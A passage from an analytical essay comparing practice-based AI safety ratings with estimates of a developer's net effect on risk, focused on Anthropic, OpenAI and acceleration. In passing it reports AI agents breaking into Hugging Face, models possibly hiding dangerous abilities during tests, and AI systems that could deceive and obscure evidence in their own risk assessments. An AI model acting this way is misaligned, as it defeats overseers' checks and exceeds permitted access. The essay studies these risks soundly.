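That concern is only part of a category worth 8% of the total, and it covers only publication. A company that kept its discoveries secret and used them to release stronger models every month could get full marks, even if its releases pushed rivals to move faster.

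The Transparency Index rewards some disclosures that AI Lab Watch might discourage. Developers can earn points by revealing a model's size and architecture and how they processed its training data. This information helps outsiders scrutinise a model, but some of it could also help a competitor build one. Wan and colleagues ask when transparency is "genuinely at odds with other values". Their index has nine indicators on computing resources, and a company gets credit for disclosing how much computing power it used to train a model, whatever the amount.

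SaferAI treats the automation of AI research as a danger that a framework should cover. It therefore gives a company credit for monitoring whether its models can speed up AI development, but does not mark the company down for using them that way. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company justify a release partly by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what rivals' models already pose, and SaferAI lists this among the changes that concern it. A fixed standard does not allow that defence, but an estimate of a developer's net effect would have to make the same kind of comparison with rivals.

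The pledge trackers measure whether companies kept their promises, so speeding up does not lower the rating of a company that never promised to slow down. The Center for AI Safety measures progress, including how much paid remote work AI agents can complete, but for the industry as a whole. It also ranks individual models by capability but keeps that ranking separate from the Risk Index, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead in capability had no direct effect on its risk score.

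Rewarding safety research could encourage some acceleration. Methods for supervising very capable models, for example, may also make those models more useful and easier to improve. AI Lab Watch and FLI both give credit for published safety research, and neither deducts points when that research also advances capabilities.

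## The case for grading practices

There are good reasons to grade AI developers on their practices rather than their net effect on risk. Outsiders can check a practice and tell which company is responsible for it, and the company can act on the grade immediately. Catastrophes are too rare to grade companies on, and publishing grades side by side may lead companies to compete on safety.

### What outsiders can check

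Whether a company ran an experiment is a matter of record. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets show, for example, that Anthropic ran controlled trials of how much Claude Opus 4.6 could help people do dangerous biology, but none for Opus 4.7. People who disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer can all confirm this. To settle Anthropic's net effect, they would first have to agree on what its rivals would have done without it.

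SaferAI's scores for twelve companies' safety frameworks are especially easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) includes the passage behind each of the 780 scores, along with the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disagrees can point to the sentence at issue.

The practices outsiders can see may not be the ones that matter most. For example, FLI leaves out how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture. A published policy can also be too vague to check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a phrase in OpenAI's first framework that reasonable observers could interpret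 differently. But raters can mark a company down for vague wording, as SaferAI does, so vagueness is a smaller problem for them than secrecy.

### What a company can change

In Summer 2026, FLI advised OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before most of its staff have access. It advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. Neither company needs a rival's cooperation to do these things. In the previous edition of its index, FLI presented its advice as ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort".

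A grade for net effect would be harder to act on than a grade for practices. A company that learned it had raised total risk by half a percentage point would not know from the grade whether to slow its research, publish less or lobby for different laws. The effect of each step would also depend on what the company's rivals did.

However, the easiest improvements may be the least valuable. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is much easier than giving a committee the power to stop a profitable release.

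Some of FLI's advice is more ambitious. It wants Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitment, and its panel maintains that companies should honour such commitments whatever their competitors do. Anthropic could also follow this advice immediately, but whether total risk would fall depends on whether its rivals carried on, and grading practices was meant to avoid that kind of question. FLI can defend the advice as a standard of responsible conduct, but to defend it as a way of reducing total risk, it would need to judge how the other companies would respond.

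### Rare catastrophes and the safety-engineering precedent

If the worst outcome is a rare catastrophe, a clean record shows very little about how safe a developer is. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has a 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but both will probably have clean records after a decade.

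If a developer's annual risk of causing a catastrophe is p, its chance of going n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 0.05 after about 3/p years, so an observer would need a clean record of that length to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the risk is below p. For a risk of 1%, that is about 300 years. Stuart Russell, one of FLI's graders, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million, which would take about 300 million years to confirm from a clean record. FLI quotes him comparing this standard to the requirements for nuclear reactors.

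Regulators of reactors and aircraft check designs, tests and procedures in advance instead of waiting for accident statistics. Stelling and colleagues take their criteria from this tradition. In their scheme, a company first states how much risk it will accept. It then chooses measurements that show when the risk is growing, and decides beforehand how well its safeguards must work once a measurement crosses a threshold. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses.

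The precedent is weaker than it looks because those industries learned which procedures work partly from accidents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that AI developers may not be able to learn the same way. Some harms could be global or irreversible, capabilities may improve faster than safeguards, and models might hide dangerous abilities during tests. These are good reasons to set standards before an accident, but they also mean that nobody has been able to check whether the graded procedures prevent catastrophes.

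In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute quoted Max Tegmark calling for binding standards like those for "medicine, food and airplanes". Drug regulators require trials that measure what happens to patients, so medicine is a precedent for measuring outcomes as well as checking procedures.

Another difference matters more for net effect. A well-run reactor doesn't normally make other companies' reactors more dangerous, so a regulator who inspects each plant separately misses little. An AI developer's work can speed up its rivals, and inspecting each company separately would not reveal that.

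### The race to the top

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that many AI companies want to look responsible, so they may improve their frameworks after a poor grade or to be seen as the best, especially if the grades are public and people regard them as legitimate. If several companies do this, standards rise across the industry in a "race to the top". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who graded companies for the first edition of FLI's index, made a similar argument when it came out. He said that such evaluations can encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches (quoted in Hardin).

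Stelling and colleagues add that comparing companies shows which practices are feasible. In their study, only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and the median score on that criterion was 0%. The other companies can't easily call the role impractical when a direct competitor has it.

Competition also discourages safety practices that slow a company down. Tegmark told Tech Brew (*AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card*, 2025) that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush products out before their competitors do. A company will presumably adopt a practice if the gain to its reputation outweighs the money and time required. Publishing a policy takes little time, so a small gain may be enough, but a company that paused for long could lose its place at the frontier. Ratings should therefore be better at improving practices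 that require small sacrifices than those that require large ones.

The Summer 2026 results fit that prediction, although they don't show that the ratings influenced the companies. Several companies published fuller frameworks while weakening their pledges to pause. FLI's panel concluded that making pauses depend on competitors encourages a race to the bottom, and Axios quoted Tegmark as saying the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Whether companies respond to ratings at all is a separate empirical question.

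Companies can also compete to appear safe. Alaga and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which a company overstates the quality of its safety framework. They see outside grading as a remedy, but a rater who relies on published promises may reward safety washing.

### From grades to law

By July 2026, FLI's panel no longer thought reputation was enough. It wanted external verification and a minimum standard that companies would have to meet even under competitive pressure. Practice grades are well suited to this because new laws regulate many of the same practices.

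In its grading sheets, FLI lists the legal provisions related to each indicator. They come from the European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and from three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These are some of the links:

| What FLI grades | EU code of practice | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
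| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, by the time of deployment |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | Match the abilities of people who might misuse the model (Appendix 3.2) | None listed |
| Human uplift trials | Named as one possible method (Measure 3.2) | None listed |
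| Limits on acceptable risk | Set measurable thresholds with safety margins (Measure 4.1) | Describe the thresholds used to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk |

Graders can compare a company's framework with the state laws, which define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to FLI, OpenAI's framework reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework that uses figures close to those in the state laws.

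Voluntary practice also influences law. In January 2025 Pistillo noted that a draft of the EU code already asked signatories to adopt a framework with essentially the same core elements as the companies' own policies. Alaga and colleagues argue that regulators may one day have to judge such frameworks and should start practising because the skills take time to develop.

Grades and laws can also correct each other's weaknesses. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less or by wording its promises vaguely. SaferAI gives lower scores for vague wording, which pushes companies towards firm promises that a regulator can enforce. Illinois's requirement for independent audits could help raters,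 who mostly have to rely on what companies say about themselves.

A good grade does not prove compliance, because FLI gives its graders the legal provisions as background, not as a marking scheme. Legal support is also weakest in the area with the lowest grades, strategies for existential risk, which FLI says the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. The provisions on testing and thresholds concern harm from a developer's own models, so a company could comply with all of them while speeding up its rivals.

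### Did the index ever claim to measure net effect?

On a modest reading, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out to grade companies' practices, so its index can't be wrong about a developer's net effect on risk, which FLI never claimed to measure. FLI writes in its two-page summary that experts evaluate companies' "safety practices", which supports this reading.

The index's presentation invites a broader conclusion. It is titled *AI Safety Index*, and on the web page for the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute says that experts rate companies on "key safety and security domains". One of the full report's main findings is that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". On the modest reading, this means that Mistral came last on safety practices, which leaves open whether its models are more dangerous than other companies'.

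Some readers use the grades to raise broader questions. A United Nations University blog post about the first edition cited Anthropic's C as evidence that even "the most safety-conscious companies" had a long way to go, which is a fair summary of a practice grade. But the post also asked whether people are ready to trust AI with their lives. That depends on what the systems can do and how widely people use them, as well as how careful the developers are.

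The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it wanted the first edition of its AI Safety Index to help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims. That purpose is more ambitious than the modest reading allows. A genuine measure works at least to some degree, so FLI has to assume that good practices reduce the danger from a company's own systems. It does not have to make the stronger assumption that a company with good practices reduces total risk.

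Reading the index as a grade of safety practices alone therefore justifies FLI's method, but it does not describe well how FLI presents the results. FLI could fix most of this problem by naming the publication an index of safety practices and stating next to the ranking that it does not compare how dangerous the companies are.

### When good process accompanies rising danger

A company can test its models carefully and find that they are becoming more dangerous. One of FLI's graders praised Anthropic's evaluations for misalignment, and the praise may well be deserved. But Anthropic assessed the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4.7 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", an earlier and more capable model.

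One correct reply is that the tests did not cause the increase and that nobody would have known about it without them, but knowing about a danger reduces it only if someone acts on the knowledge. A better reply is that a complete set of practices includes a limit on risk. If a company states how much risk it will accept and stops when it reaches that level, that limits how dangerous its own systems can become, however capable they are.

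Alaga and colleagues would grade a company's safety framework partly on whether following it would keep risk acceptable, whatever the rest of the industry does, so even a company with the best procedures in the industry could fail on this criterion. They note that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

The limits are missing in practice. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop. For now, defenders of practice grades have to concede that a company can earn a high grade while the danger from its own systems grows. Even a firm limit on those systems would not cover the risk a company adds by making its rivals move faster.

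## The case that the top-graded developer can still raise total risk

A developer can raise total risk (a positive N) even if its systems are safer than the ones that would replace them (a negative O). This happens when the risk from the acceleration it causes (A) is greater than the combined reduction in risk from its safer systems and its help with other developers' safety (S). Anthropic's critics think it fits this description. Anthropic replies that its rivals would have advanced anyway, and that a careful company can do more about the danger if it is at the frontier than if it is behind.

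### How a careful developer speeds up the field

A successful product shows rivals what is worth building. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff the company would focus on coding tools and business customers. OpenAI's executives cited Anthropic's rise as a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI now believed launching so many products at once had left it vulnerable. By July, when it launched a coding-focused "superapp", the company had dropped side projects such as its video generator, Sora. Daring Fireball's *Shocking No One, Fidji Simo, Would-Be Usurper, Is Out at OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "abruptly pivoted" after falling behind Anthropic.

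This is better evidence of cause than one release following another, because OpenAI's executives named Anthropic as a reason. But it concerns the direction of OpenAI's work more than its speed. Coding ability is especially useful for automating AI research, so moving effort from video to coding probably brought stronger systems closer. The reports don't show by how much, or whether OpenAI would have made the same move a few months later without Anthropic.

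A developer with a reputation for safety may also attract money and people who would not otherwise have gone into frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says the company boasted of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares. The share sale showed how much Anthropic can raise, but not how much of the money was new to AI. Some investors told Reuters they expected to buy into both Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales, so Anthropic was not simply taking OpenAI's funding, but these investors may have been dividing a fixed AI budget between the two. Similarly, an engineer who would otherwise have joined OpenAI adds little to the total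 effort by joining Anthropic, whereas one who would have done safety research at a university adds a good deal.

Competition can also bring releases forward. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Astra soon accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expenses company Ramp, against 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Three sources then told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, The Straits Times reported on 19 September. A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two cheaper models related to Astra, within hours of each other.

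The sources linked Anthropic's plans to OpenAI's launch, so the case shows competitive pressure on release decisions, but here the pressure was on Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, also points out that none of the three models was a major step up in capability, and Anthropic said it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment testing to date. Releasing a cheaper model sooner mostly changes how many people can use a capability, not when the capability first exists.

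Competitive pressure does not always override safety, either. On 1 September, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that Astra was coming soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had slowed work on later models where necessary to leave time for safety, according to *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

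Published research can also help other developers move faster. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which agents running on Claude carried out an open-ended research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, gives the results on a scale where 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

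This was safety research, but a rival could use a similar team of agents to make its models more capable. Anthropic released the technique but doesn't report that any rival has used it this way, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic tries to limit this kind of spread. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

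Critics worry most about the use of AI to build better AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck, so the company speeds up less than its programmers do.

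These figures are good evidence that Anthropic works faster because of its own models. Since Anthropic is at the frontier, its faster progress can count towards A even if no rival changes anything. But the figures don't show how much sooner the frontier moves, because OpenAI also uses coding agents internally and would presumably have continued without Anthropic. Some of the speed-up may reach rivals directly. Meta, which builds its own models, has been one of Anthropic's largest customers, according to The Straits Times, but the article doesn't say whether Meta uses Claude to build them.

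### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's systems carry a 1.75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the systems that would replace them carry 3%. O is then −1.25 percentage points. Suppose also that the developer's work brings the frontier forward by six months, and that each lost month adds 0.3 points of risk. A is then 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. If the developer has no effect on the safety of others, S is zero and:

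N = −1.25 + 1.8 − 0 = +0.55

The developer's systems are about 40% less dangerous than their replacements, but the developer still raises total risk by 0.55 points.

The developer has no net effect on total risk when its acceleration adds as much risk as its safer systems remove. At 0.3 points per month of acceleration, this happens at 1.25 / 0.3 ≈ 4.2 months. The developer slightly reduces total risk if it brings the frontier forward by four months, but increases total risk if it does so by five.

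Now suppose other developers adopt its safety research and this removes 1 point of risk. With the original six months, N = −1.25 + 1.8 − 1 = −0.45, so the developer makes the world safer. The break-even point rises to 2.25 / 0.3 = 7.5 months. In general, if v is the risk added by each lost month, the break-even number of months is (S − O) / v.

The result is just as sensitive to the value of a month. This table gives N in percentage points, with O at −1.25 and no spillover:

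| Frontier brought forward by | 0.1 points a month | 0.3 points a month | 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| 4 months | −0.85 | −0.05 | +0.75 |
| 6 months | −0.65 | +0.55 | +1.75 |

The developer gets the same practice grade in all nine cases because its tests, policies and disclosures don't change. The 1-point spillover need not change the grade either, because a count of safety papers is the same whether or not rivals use them.

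### What the critics argue

Some of the people who grade Anthropic also criticize it. Several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained about "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention".

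They are concerned about control as well as speed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic acknowledges in its safety framework that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and that these systems may be very capable of deception and of obscuring evidence. If that is right, automating AI research could increase A and also make the company's own systems more dangerous, because its checks would depend partly on the systems it is checking.

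Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, argues that the researchers who founded Anthropic acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. In his account, they repeatedly chose to speed up AI development and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so.

Much of Ellen's evidence predates Anthropic. Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Anthropic says that its founding team led the effort to train GPT-3 and that members of the team developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size and training grow. Ellen cites reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that Amodei insisted on making GPT-3 as large as possible when some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, but Google did not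 pool its computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-3 sped up the field, because so few organisations were willing to spend heavily on large language models at the time. But GPT-3 would still exist if Anthropic's founders had never started the company, so its effects don't belong in the company's N. Those effects do bear on how much to trust the founders' judgement when they say a new step forward is justified.

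Ellen also argues that founding Anthropic shortened timelines so much that nothing else the company did could make up for it. His evidence here is weaker. He points out that Anthropic was the first to offer a model that could take in 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) at once, in July 2023, and the first to release an agent that operates a computer's browser, in October 2024, but he concedes that neither was a major advance. He also accepts that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases, but says it has still been reckless.

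Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning that race. Anthropic's commercial success means it would have a lot to lose if it acted on its warnings and its competitors didn't, though this success doesn't prove the warnings are insincere.

### The defence of working at the frontier

Anthropic's original defence was about research. In 2023 it gave four reasons why safety researchers need the most capable models:

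- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles, is one of them.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

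Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. As an example of its own restraint, it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial boom began while Claude was still unreleased. This supports Anthropic's claim that one company's restraint doesn't stop the others, although Ellen would reply that ChatGPT depended on work by Anthropic's founders.

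The research argument justifies having a model near the frontier, but not leading the field. A company could study most of the same problems with a model a few months behind the best, or with early access to another developer's model. In *Anthropic*, a note on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak also objects that Anthropic's founders, investors and employees all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that the essay doesn't explain how they will resist those incentives.

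A second defence is that some developer will lead, so it should be a careful one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that many actors can now build powerful AI, so how each of them does it "matters enormously". For example, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. This claim about O is a good reason to prefer a safer developer to a less safe one at the same level of capability, but it leaves open whether the safer developer's presence makes capabilities rise sooner.

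Being at the frontier may also give a developer influence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the aim is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others compete with it on safety. Influence also matters for slowing the frontier, because only companies at or near it can do so. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A similar appeal from people outside the industry would probably have had less influence.

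The last part of the defence is that rivals would advance anyway. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that any one company could pause immediately, but that this would only "change who the front-runner is". It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause, and OpenAI endorsed the option of one in June 2026. But the Future of Life Institute found that all three positions depend on several companies in several countries stopping together, and that none of the three companies has promised to go first.

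In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI also argued for releasing progressively more powerful systems instead of waiting, so that people could learn from each one. Altman added that starting earlier might make later progress more gradual, because developers who wait while chips improve may then be able to scale up very suddenly. Ellen replies that AI companies' demand is one reason manufacturers make more chips, so an early start may not use up the surplus. If Altman is right, a month of acceleration adds less risk than it seems to, and some acceleration could even reduce risk.

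OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This shows that a leading developer can stop some work without waiting for an international agreement, but a partial pause after an incident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its place at the frontier.

### Where the two sides disagree

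Much of the dispute is about how replaceable Anthropic is. If another company would have reached the same capabilities two months later, Anthropic has brought the frontier forward by only two months, and A in the worked example falls from 1.8 to 0.6. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported that the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable had "opened a large gap" with the next-best models. On that evidence, removing either company alone would have set the frontier back little, since the other was already at the frontier, but removing both would have set it back a good deal.

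However, a close race is poor evidence that each company is replaceable in the longer run. OpenAI might be level with Anthropic partly because Anthropic pushed it, in which case the gap between them is a poor guide to where OpenAI would be if Anthropic had never existed. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI would have felt pressure anyway. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that a big part of it was pushing to improve its models faster. Fortune (2025) attributed this to heightened competition in general, not to Anthropic alone.

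The defence works only if Anthropic is easy to replace in capability but hard to replace in safety. This is coherent, since a rival could match Claude's abilities without matching the care that went into it. But Anthropic can't claim both that it must stay in front because its lead gives it unusual influence and that its lead makes no difference to how fast others move.

The two sides disagree more about the value of a month's delay by one company alone than about whether extra time is valuable. Anthropic says that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", and Amodei now wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. But if Anthropic slows down alone and a less careful company takes the lead, a smaller A may come with a larger O. The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time, and is greater if governments write and enforce safety rules than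 if nothing changes.

Six months can also cover more AI progress than it used to. According to Anthropic's essay, the length of task AI models can reliably complete had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling roughly every four. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 at the old rate and 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 at the new one. If safety research and legislation have not sped up to match, bringing the frontier forward by six months probably does more damage now than it did a few years ago.

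Finally, the two sides disagree about whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices or only its speed. OpenAI's move into coding is a documented case of a rival following Anthropic's commercial lead. The evidence that rivals copy its safety practices is mixed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, although governments were also asking for them. But when Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks, those of Anthropic's rivals had no detailed equivalent of its executive risk officer.

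Critics who say that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment weakened everyone's safety frameworks accept that the company has influence, which suggests that its earlier, stricter policy may have done some good. But rivals may follow a retreat more readily than an advance, because it saves them time and money. OpenAI's framework allows for this by stating that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust its requirements". The evidence collected by the Future of Life Institute includes no matching clause that would tighten those requirements when a rival becomes more careful. In the worked example, the developer needs to remove 0.55 points of risk through its influence on others to break even, and any lowering of other developers' standards adds to that amount.

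## The case for weighting practices by capability and scale of deployment

A rater could keep the Future of Life Institute's practice grades and weight them by how much harm each company's systems could do. The result would fall between a grade for practices alone and an estimate of net effect on risk. The argument for weighting is that a safeguard removes more danger when the system is more capable and more widely used. If two companies fail to test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon, the omission matters more at the company whose model is better at biology.

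### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The idea comes from the way disaster planners break down risk. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' official terminology, defines the risk of a disaster as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies a shorter version to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

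A chemical plant can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In the equation risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, and the equation is not meant for calculating a number. Weighting makes sense because of this interaction. Protective clothing, for example, prevents more injuries at a plant that uses deadly chemicals than at one that uses mild ones.

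For an AI developer, hazard is roughly what its systems can do, and exposure is how many people and other systems they reach. The exposure weight in the example below combines hazard and exposure. The developer's safeguards remove some share of the danger. Society's defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, matter too, but they are much the same whichever company's model an attacker uses.

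### Rules that already tighten with capability, compute or revenue

Developers and legislators already ask more of those who build more powerful systems.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards before release for High, and during development as well for Critical |
| EU AI Act | Training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, or the European Commission designates the model | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
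| California's SB 53 | Training uses more than 10²⁶ operations and the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Most of the law's duties |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds like OpenAI's in nine of the twelve safety frameworks then published. Pistillo calls these thresholds a proxy for risk, because companies presume that a model above a certain level is too dangerous without extra protection.

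The European rules come closest to an exposure weight. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider a model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users when deciding whether to designate it. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once 10,000 business users in the EU have access to it.

Computing power and revenue are cruder measures. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in four years with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would fall below California's threshold. Revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500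 million in response to the bill's opponents.

Thresholds also let a small difference in computing power or revenue decide whether a rule applies to a company. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the limits. A rating can avoid this problem by using a continuous weight, so that a small increase in computing power or revenue changes the result only a little. A law needs a clearer cutoff, but California's can be updated. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

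### A worked example

Residual hazard is the danger left after safeguards. A simple formula for it is:

residual hazard = exposure weight × (1 − score / 4.3)

The score is a company's overall score from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and 4.3 is the value of an A+. The table uses FLI's Summer 2026 scores, but the weights are invented.

| Company | Score | Weight | Share of danger left | Residual hazard |
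|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 10 | 38% | 3.81 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 7 | 53% | 3.73 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 2 | 92% | 1.85 |

Mistral came last in FLI's index, but here it has less than half of Anthropic's residual hazard. Its practices remove very little danger, but its systems posed less to begin with. Anthropic's residual hazard is larger than Mistral's whenever Anthropic's weight is more than 0.923 / 0.381 ≈ 2.4 times Mistral's. The order of the top two, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is much less secure, because Google DeepMind's residual hazard would be higher than Anthropic's if its weight were 7.2 instead of 7.

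Under the formula, if Anthropic raised its score by one point, to a B+, its residual hazard would fall by 10 / 4.3 ≈ 2.33, which is more than Mistral's entire residual hazard. The same improvement at Mistral would remove only 0.47. A regulator with few inspectors would therefore reduce hazard more by sending them to Anthropic, even though Mistral's practices are much worse.

### Does a grade measure the share of danger removed?

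The formula assumes that a company's score measures how much of the danger it poses is removed by its safety practices. A company with an A+ would therefore pose no danger, and the practices of a company with a score of zero would achieve nothing. This is a strong assumption, and FLI does not make it. It is least plausible for the part of the score that comes from information sharing, since publishing a model's instructions does little by itself to prevent a catastrophe.

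The next table keeps the same weights but varies the assumption about how much danger practices remove. In the second row, they remove half as much as the scores imply. In the third, the share removed is the square root of score / 4.3, so a few basic practices account for most of the reduction.

| Share of danger removed | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Mistral | Anthropic exceeds Mistral if its weight is more than |
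|---|---|---|---|---|
| score / 4.3 | 3.81 | 3.73 | 1.85 | 2.4 times as large |
| Half of score / 4.3 | 6.91 | 5.36 | 1.92 | 1.4 times as large |
| Square root of score / 4.3 | 2.13 | 2.21 | 1.45 | 3.4 times as large |

Mistral has the lowest residual hazard in every row, so that result depends more on the invented weights than on exactly what a grade means. Residual hazard follows the weights more closely when practices do less to reduce hazard.

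The existential safety grades are more relevant than the overall scores to the danger of losing control of an AI system. Anthropic has a D+ for existential safety and Mistral has an F. If FLI rounds these grades down, Anthropic's residual hazard would be larger than Mistral's once its weight was somewhere between 1.2 and 1.7 times Mistral's.

### What should set the weight

The most direct evidence is what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. That would justify a high weight for hacking even if Mythos had few users.

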